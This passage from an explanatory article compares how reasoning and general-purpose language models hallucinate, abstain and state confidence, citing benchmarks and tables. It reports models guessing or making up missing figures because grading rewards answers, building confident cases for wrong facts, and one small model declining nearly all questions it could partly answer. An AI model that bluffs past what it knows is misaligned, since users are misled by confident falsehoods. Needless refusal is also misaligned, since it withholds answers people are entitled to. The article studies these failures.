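|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

All three models in the table are reasoning models, so it compares generations and sizes of one type, not reasoning models with general-purpose ones. The newer and more capable o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 attempted about 63% of the questions and o3 about 92%. Of the answers they gave, 25% of o1's and 36% of o3's were wrong, so reliability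 did decline, but by less than the doubled hallucination rate suggests. The much smaller o4-mini was less accurate than either but still attempted 84%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger public test of current models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and publishes the results. Its hallucination rate uses the last denominator in the 100-question example, dividing wrong answers by all the questions that the model got wrong, answered only in part or declined. In its net score, a wrong answer cancels a right one and declining carries no penalty. The general-purpose model in the example would have a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 30 and 75% for the reasoning model.

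On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be roughly 57%, which means it guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer. At high effort, its net score of 64 and accuracy of 77% imply about the same rate.

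Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with reasoning off. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone is not a reason to choose a model.

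Hallucination rates differed widely between developers in both 2025 and 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at 28%, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 at high effort or for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post from June 2026, gives second-hand rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, without stating the effort settings. The gap between developers is several times as large as the change that Fan and colleagues measured when they turned reasoning on. The comparison is rough because the denominators differ, but it suggests that how a developer trains a model to handle questions it can't answer matters more than whether the model reasons.

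GPT-5.5's hallucination rates also differ widely between tests. It was wrong on about 5% of the questions about grids, where the answers were in the prompt or followed from it, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions at 57% with the model at its highest effort setting. If the 86% comes from a similar setting, it applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

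Version 1.1 of this benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so comparing generations takes some care. The best accuracy was 57% on the original set when GPT-5.5 led, and it is now 79% on the harder set. This 22-point increase therefore understates how much models' knowledge has improved. Hallucination rates haven't shown the same pattern. Gemini's rate went from among the highest at launch to the lowest, while the most accurate model still guesses at more than half of what it doesn't know.

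## When models decline to answer

A model that declines a question instead of guessing warns the user that its answer may be wrong. Abstention is the simplest reliability signal because it has only two values. It is useful if the model would have got most of the declined questions wrong, which researchers can check only by making it answer them anyway.

The general-purpose model in the 100-question test got 40 right and 20 wrong and declined 40. Suppose it had been forbidden to decline, and had got 10 of those 40 right and 30 wrong. It would then have 50 right answers, including 10 it would have withheld, and 50 wrong ones, including 30 it would have withheld. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,500 pairs. In 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, the model would have given the right answer and withheld the wrong one. Another 1,100 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (1,200 +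 550) / 2,500 = 0.70. If the model had instead got about 27 of the 40 right, the same two-thirds as on the questions it chose to answer, the AUROC would be about 0.5, and its refusals would not indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong.

When a model can abstain, it sets the threshold for answering instead of the caller, and that threshold may be a poor one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. Moon prompted them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 50%, and to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". On average they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, so an answer was likely to be correct. But one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500, and when Moon forbade it to decline, it got 32% of those right, so abstention would have lost the user about 155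 correct answers.

A refusal can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that declined to describe an invented term or name and found false statements about related things in 11. The models that declined to describe invented concepts most often also tended to decline more real ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

### Not knowing, unanswerable questions and policy

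Models decline for different reasons, not all of which bear on reliability. Sometimes the question has an answer that the model doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Another model might know the date, so whether declining is right depends on the model.

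Other questions are impossible for any model to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Any single dose a model gave would be a guess, however much it knew about medicine.

A model may also refuse because its developer's policy forbids the answer, as with instructions for making a weapon. Such a refusal is no evidence of whether the model would have answered correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude these refusals from their benchmark. Counting them would make a model with a strict policy look like one that can detect the limits of its knowledge.

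### Reasoning effort and the willingness to answer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search, varying how long the models reasoned. They instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning rarely improved accuracy much. The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, often changed, but not always in the same direction. On SimpleQA, it rose by 25 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, 12 in o3-mini and 9 in GPT-5, and fell by about 4 in Grok-3 mini and 12 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

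The researchers picked out the questions on which a model hallucinated at one effort level but not at the other. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a question at high effort, it declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in only 6.9%. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high effort were on questions that it had declined at low effort. These percentages cover only the selected questions, but they show that the change in effort mostly affected whether the models answered, not what they could recall.

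The hallucination rate is a product of two things:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

If a model answers half the questions and gets 60% of those wrong, its error rate across all questions is 30%. If it answers 80% of the questions and still gets 60% of those wrong, the rate rises to 48%, and if it answers only 40%, the rate falls to 24%. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons but doesn't set how sure it must be before it answers, so changing the setting can raise or lower the rate.

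The traces of gpt-oss-20b show how reasoning can push a model towards answering. In one, the model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. On SimpleQA, its wrong final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort, which left more room to build a case for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash started answering more often because a larger budget let it finish its reasoning. With 256 tokens it sometimes ran out of room and declined, whereas with 512 it finished and gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues leave open why Grok-3 mini answered less often instead. A long trace can also let a model notice that it has no good evidence, and training may determine whether a model more often does this or builds a case for a wrong answer.

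They do explain why accuracy barely moves, by putting a number on the limit set by what the model has stored. Let I be the amount of information the weights hold about the answer, and m the number of equally likely answers. The chance of failing to give the right answer is then at least

1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that the model never saw, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. If longer reasoning leads a model to answer more questions of this kind, nearly all the extra answers will be false. When GPT-5 mini could search, however, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41% to 53% and cut its hallucination rate from 17% to 8%. Without search, more reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its hallucination rate by more than 10 points.

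Zhao and colleagues also compared several models with reasoning off and on. Their SimpleQA figures show how often each model declined and how reliable its remaining answers were.

| Model | Declined, off → on | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% → 43.7% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 54.9% → 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% → 37.3% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 84.6% → 64.8% |
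| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% → 29.5% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 69.8% → 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.5% → 27.8% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62.0% → 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1% → 66.7% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95.3% → 90.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.4% → 63.5% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92.4% → 90.7% |

Reasoning made the two GPT-5 models' answers much more reliable. For the other four models, it mainly changed how many questions they answered. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell by 47 points, yet nine in ten of the answers it still gave were wrong. The rows for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 aren't directly comparable with the rest, because the researchers removed the invitation to say "I don't know" from their prompts after both models declined more than 80% of questions under the usual one. Claude's prompt also told it to use its whole thinking budget when reasoning was on.

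### Unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests whether models recognize questions they shouldn't answer directly. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | An unsolved problem or a future event |
| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
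| Stale information | A fact that changed after the model's training data ended |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted answer |
| Underspecified context | A mathematics problem with everything but the final question deleted |
| Underspecified intent | A question whose answer depends on which country the user means |

The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining here includes asking for the missing detail or pointing out that leopards have no wings. A judge model classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall barely changed with model size across the 20 models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama.

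Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models abstain 24% less on average. They compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had raised their accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary figures, they often made them up and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for o1's effort setting were mixed.

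The 24% figure comes from two early-2025 models that learned to reason by imitating traces, so it shouldn't be taken as the effect of reasoning in general. Tülu 3, a family of open models with a copy released after each stage of training, provides some separate evidence about reinforcement learning. Its recall mostly improved during instruction tuning and preference training, though not for underspecified context, and then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The survey by Wang and colleagues also cites a study by Song and colleagues that found reasoning models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions.

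The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their traces than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. Jung and Gonen found a similar gap with invented terms. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrongly accepted a term as real 4% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 55% of the time when asked about its meaning. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model, so part of the problem is that models don't treat abstaining as an expected reply.

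### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because of how developers train and test them. Some errors begin in pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but ordinary grading discourages this. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for declining.

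In the 100-question example, the general-purpose model scores 40% if it declines when unsure and 50% if it guesses. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard therefore has a reason to train it to guess, even though guessing raises its wrong answers from 20 to 50.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

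p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 75% it expects nothing either way, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points and should decline. Under this rule the general-purpose model scores 40 − 60 = −20 if it declines when unsure and 50 − 150 = −100 if it always guesses, so guessing no longer pays.

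The argument that grading rewards guessing applies to both reasoning and general-purpose models. Reasoning fixes some errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. But guessing still scores better than declining whenever reasoning fails to settle the answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may strengthen the incentive to guess, since it normally uses the same grading scheme as a training signal. Tülu 3's loss of recall is consistent with this, but Qwen3 declines much more often when reasoning, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

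Grading can't be the whole explanation, because developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from a few percent to more than 90%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so preference training rewards confidence too. Any scoring rule is also limited because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a penalty makes declining the better choice when a model's chance of being right is low but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate that chance accurately. Kalai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude because they leave out hedging, asking a question or omitting a doubtful detail.

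### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them the penalty might be enough if they already had a usable sense of their chances of being right. DeepSeek-V3.2 took the test with reasoning off and on. Its results on Humanity's Last Exam, shown below, are averaged over penalties of 10 or more, on a scale where always declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores about −1.

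| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 85% | 76% |
| Decisions consistent with its stated confidence | 18% | 12% |
| Average score | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Average score if stated confidence had decided | −0.12 | −0.03 |

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a model with an average confidence of 76% should usually decline. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost fewer points but was no better at declining when its confidence was low. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to any of them.

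Some tests have found models more responsive. The argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the paper's case study abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined everything. The wording of the instruction can also matter a great deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), one version of an instruction to abstain below a stated confidence had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, but 13 of 20 paraphrases made it abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

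Moon's experiment separates the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate but lowered it by 0.8 points. The rate had little room to rise, but without the line, when it had plenty of room, the same threshold increase lowered it by 5.5 points. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. These were mostly small general-purpose models, so the result may not apply to large reasoning models.

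A caller can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' test, this improved the average score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties. Moon used a separate confidence estimate, adjusted using answers already marked right or wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, this let through 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models themselves chose to answer 7%. But when Moon adjusted the estimate on one set of trivia questions and used it on a set about more obscure facts, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than declining every question.

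## Stated confidence in reasoning and general-purpose models

A caller who applies a threshold outside the model needs a confidence score for every answer. The cheapest way to get one is to ask the model, which adds only a few tokens and works even when the developer hides the token probabilities and the reasoning trace. Researchers have tested whether reasoning models give more reliable scores. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results comes from differences in which models they compared and how they asked for the score.

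### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. Mei and colleagues, for example, asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Other prompts have the model choose from a list of labelled bins. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ten bins in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A researcher can score the phrase the model chooses as the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) counts as 85%.

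A prompt can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give Canberra 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, and the caller would take Canberra as the answer with a confidence of 80%. Writing down the alternatives may stop a model from assigning nearly all the probability to its first guess. A related prompt asks the model to break the problem into steps and give a confidence after each one.

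Another method is a second pass. After getting an answer, the caller sends a second request with the question and the answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be right. This request can continue the same conversation or start a new session.

Rewording the request for confidence changes the number a model gives. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of the request, which changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage), replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or offered a list of phrases. The stated confidence in an answer varied across the seven versions with an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points when the researchers reworded only the request for the answer.

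The meaning of stated confidence also depends on when the model reports it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question at all, from confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. Stated confidence may not be purely an estimate of correctness, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that it predicts whether a model will commit to its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

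### Matched pairs

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with general-purpose counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, had short factual questions. The other four, drawn from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, had multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics and other subjects. The prompt told every model to work out an answer step by step, assess its confidence in that answer, and choose one of the ten confidence bins. Three of the reasoning models rarely began the confidence assessment on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their reasoning traces to start it.

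These are the TriviaQA results for three of the families.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | General-purpose | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill | Reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reasoning | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 |
| GLM-4 | General-purpose | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 | Reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | General-purpose | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 |
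| EXAONE-Deep | Reasoning | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 |

On TriviaQA, the models in each family are about equally accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain much of the improvement in ECE. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE (0.209 vs. 0.246).

The improvement in AUROC is less certain. R1-Distill's advantage over Qwen2.5-Instruct is only 0.013, and when Yoon and colleagues drew five new samples of questions, each model's AUROC varied by about 0.02. The advantage also disappeared when R1-Distill picked its tokens with some randomness, as its developer recommends, instead of always taking the most probable one. Its ECE stayed well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's in both checks. Reasoning therefore brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy in both this pair and the GLM pair, but it clearly improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones only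 in the GLM pair.

The researchers counted 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model did better on all three metrics: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. In the other three, all on multiple-choice sets, the general-purpose model had the higher AUROC. The appendix contains a fourth exception that the researchers did not count. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, R1-Distill's ECE was 0.105, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.094.

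A bigger problem is that the preprint's main tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, to three decimal places on all six datasets. At least one model's figures were almost certainly copied by mistake, which puts six or more of the 36 comparisons in doubt. Yoon and colleagues kept the count of 33 in the abstract of the published version. Qwen3-32B would otherwise be the best test, because the same model can run with thinking on or off. The duplication doesn't appear in a separate experiment, in which the models stated their confidence only as a phrase, with no numerical range. There, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

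Yoon and colleagues attribute the three AUROC exceptions to the multiple-choice format. When a general-purpose model's own answer appeared among the options, its stated confidence tended to be 95%. When its answer was missing, the model picked the closest option and gave a confidence of 85%. They call the resulting advantage in AUROC "unearned". That seems too harsh, because a caller who can see that the 85% answers are wrong more often can use the difference, whatever its source. But this clue isn't available on open questions, which have no options to compare an answer with.

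The form of the reply matters a great deal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill on TriviaQA with three ways of stating confidence.

| Reply | ECE, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | AUROC, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase with its range | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Phrase alone | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.756 → 0.762 |
| Bare number | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |

When the models gave bare numbers, R1-Distill lost nearly all of its advantage in calibration but gained one in discrimination. In all four families, the reasoning model had a higher AUROC with bare numbers than its general-purpose counterpart, by 0.05 to 0.15 on TriviaQA. The differences in ECE were less consistent, and on NonambigQA GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306, much worse than GLM-4's 0.217. Since users ask for a number in most everyday prompts, the reasoning models' better ranking may be more useful to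 a caller than the better ECE that the study emphasizes.

In the original test, better prompts didn't make general-purpose models as well calibrated as reasoning models. Of the alternatives that Yoon and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-Instruct, asking for confidence after each step gave the lowest ECE on TriviaQA, but at 0.107 it was still more than twice R1-Distill's. Asking for four guesses with probabilities gave a slightly higher ECE of 0.141.

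### What the detours contribute

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the many second thoughts in a reasoning trace. One of their examples asks which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever the researchers cut off its trace and made it reply, but its confidence varied. It rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when he was ruled out.

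To see whether this happened in general, they cut each trace at ten-percent intervals and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. The general-purpose models, which wrote ordinary step-by-step explanations, mostly showed no clear trend, and a few measures got worse.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill's traces, gave them back to the model and asked for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, removing the trace altogether lowered the model's accuracy by 3 points, while the other edits hardly changed it.

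| Trace given to R1-Distill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours and alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Cutting the detours raised the ECE from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no trace. Cutting the model's explicit discussion of its own confidence harmed calibration much less. Cutting the hedges worsened calibration but improved discrimination, because the model then almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The 95% answers were usually right and the 65% answers usually wrong, so the stated confidences ranked the answers well but were too high.

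This experiment probably overstates the value of detours somewhat. GPT-4.1 did the editing and kept only the text that directly supported the final answer. A model may be overconfident after reading such a one-sided case, even if it would have been more careful while writing its own short explanation.

In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues avoided that problem by adding detours instead of removing them. They gave general-purpose models three of R1-Distill's traces as examples to follow. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as GLM-Z1's, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The 0.150 was measured when GLM-4 gave its answer and its confidence in separate turns. Its ECE was 0.084 when it gave both in one turn, so the real gain is smaller but still large. Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE improved less, from 0.135 to 0.091. A caller with a general-purpose model can therefore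 get part of the benefit through the prompt, but the replies will be much longer.

### Better than before and still overconfident

Mei and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On difficult questions, the models typically stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and o3-mini and Gemini were the worst. Changing the prompt made little difference, whether it asked for a plain number, step-by-step analysis, a confidence for each step or five guesses.

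The models were better calibrated on tests where they were more accurate. All four looked well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older tests on which they made few mistakes, and poorly calibrated on GPQA and SimpleQA, where they made many. Their high accuracy on the older tests hid their overconfidence. The correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tests was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude.

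These results don't contradict Yoon and colleagues'. A model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be badly overconfident. On NonambigQA, for example, R1-Distill was right 49% of the time and had an ECE of 0.195, which is poor but better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.297. Mei and colleagues tested no general-purpose models under the same conditions, so their study can't show whether reasoning increased or reduced overconfidence.

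Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were tested at different levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more, because the models' confidence increased more than their accuracy.

The effect is clearest on the questions a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This average rose by 7 percentage points in o3-mini between low and high effort, and by about 2 in Claude.

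This is harder to reconcile with Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration improves over the course of a trace, even on factual questions. But the two experiments measure different things. Reading out the confidence partway through a trace shows what the model loses by stopping early, whereas raising the effort extends reasoning that would have ended on its own. When Yoon and colleagues extended finished traces by adding "Wait" at the end, calibration didn't reliably improve either.

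### Mathematics, science and facts

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose models with reasoning models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and finds a clear difference between the two kinds of question. The study's Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after further reinforcement learning, so the first three columns below show models from one line of development. The models stated their confidence as a percentage, and the table gives their ECE.

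| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |

Imitation lowered the ECE on mathematics and science, and reinforcement learning lowered it further. On factual questions, imitation raised the ECE and reinforcement learning only returned it to its starting level. The large DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with a much lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests.

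Much of the improvement in mathematics comes from accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

average confidence = accuracy + ECE

On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B got 9.7% of the answers right, which puts its average confidence at about 85% (0.10 + 0.75). R1-Distill, the reasoning model, got 65.7% right, which puts its average confidence at about 90% (0.66 + 0.24). The reasoning model's confidence was closer to its accuracy because it got far more answers right, not because it was less confident.

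AUROC also improved on AIME, from 0.695 in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.813 in R1-Distill and 0.928 in Skywork-OR1. The Qwen2.5-32B value is rough because the model got only about 29 of 300 attempts right, but AUROC rose similarly on GPQA, from 0.603 to about 0.79 in both reasoning models. On SimpleQA the three models scored 0.615, 0.611 and 0.615, so reasoning didn't help them tell the facts they knew from the ones they didn't.

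DeepSeek-R1's better calibration on facts does seem to involve lower confidence. By the same arithmetic, average confidence on the factual questions both models answered was about 77% for DeepSeek-V3 and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC on SimpleQA was barely higher, at 0.705 against 0.695 for DeepSeek-V3.

Zeng and colleagues found R1-Distill-32B worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions, while Yoon and colleagues found it better. The reply format explains part of the difference, since R1-Distill's advantage in ECE nearly vanished when bare numbers replaced the labelled bins. The question sets also differ in difficulty, with SimpleQA far harder than TriviaQA. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 of the factual questions, whereas R1-Distill declined only 76. They left declined questions out of the ECE, which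 excluded many that Qwen2.5-32B would probably have got wrong. On questions that both kinds of model answered, R1-Distill's ECE was still higher, but not by much (0.640 against 0.591).

Xia and colleagues also compared reasoning and general-purpose models on short factual questions, and report highly similar trends across ten kinds of confidence score. They suggest that the type of model makes little difference because such questions need little reasoning. For stated confidence, however, the reasoning models had both a higher ECE and a higher AUROC on all four question sets. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.46 for the reasoning models and 0.35 for the general-purpose models, and the AUROC was 0.66 and 0.59, respectively.

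This is weak evidence about reasoning. The reasoning group consisted of two small Ministral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while the other group included models with 70 billion or more. Size could easily explain the higher ECE. Size is less likely to explain the higher AUROC, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' results for bare numbers.

Both groups had a weakness that ECE doesn't measure. When a model gave two different answers to the same question on different attempts, the gap in its stated confidence was only about 6 points larger than when it gave the same answer in different words. Two conflicting answers can't normally both be right, so the gap between their scores should often be much larger if the scores are to be useful.

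### A second opinion from the same model

Asking an overconfident model to check its work might help. Mei and colleagues gave a model's answer and reasoning trace to a fresh session of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate, without letting it change the answer. They tried three versions. In the mildest, they asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. In a stricter one, they told it to find flaws in the reasoning. In the strictest, they also hid the first session's confidence.

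The mild version slightly raised the average ECE, and the two critical versions lowered it. Criticism made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing its own work. The share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a second pass, which worsened DeepSeek-R1's calibration on SimpleQA, raising the ECE from 0.324 to 0.551. This seems to contradict Mei and colleagues' result for the same model and test. However, Zeng and colleagues continued the same conversation and asked the model to evaluate its confidence, which is closer to Mei and colleagues' mild version than to their critical ones. The mild version also raised the average ECE on SimpleQA. These results suggest that a second pass helps only if the prompt tells the model to look for mistakes,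 and that even then it needs testing on each model.

General-purpose models gained more from Zeng and colleagues' second pass than reasoning models did. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.752 to 0.289 on AIME and from 0.623 to 0.506 on SimpleQA. One possible reason is that a reasoning model already checks its answer in the first trace, so a second pass adds little except another chance to become overconfident.

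Callers can't fully repeat Mei and colleagues' experiment with today's closed models, because the developers return at most a summary of the reasoning trace. A second session given only the summary may miss the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

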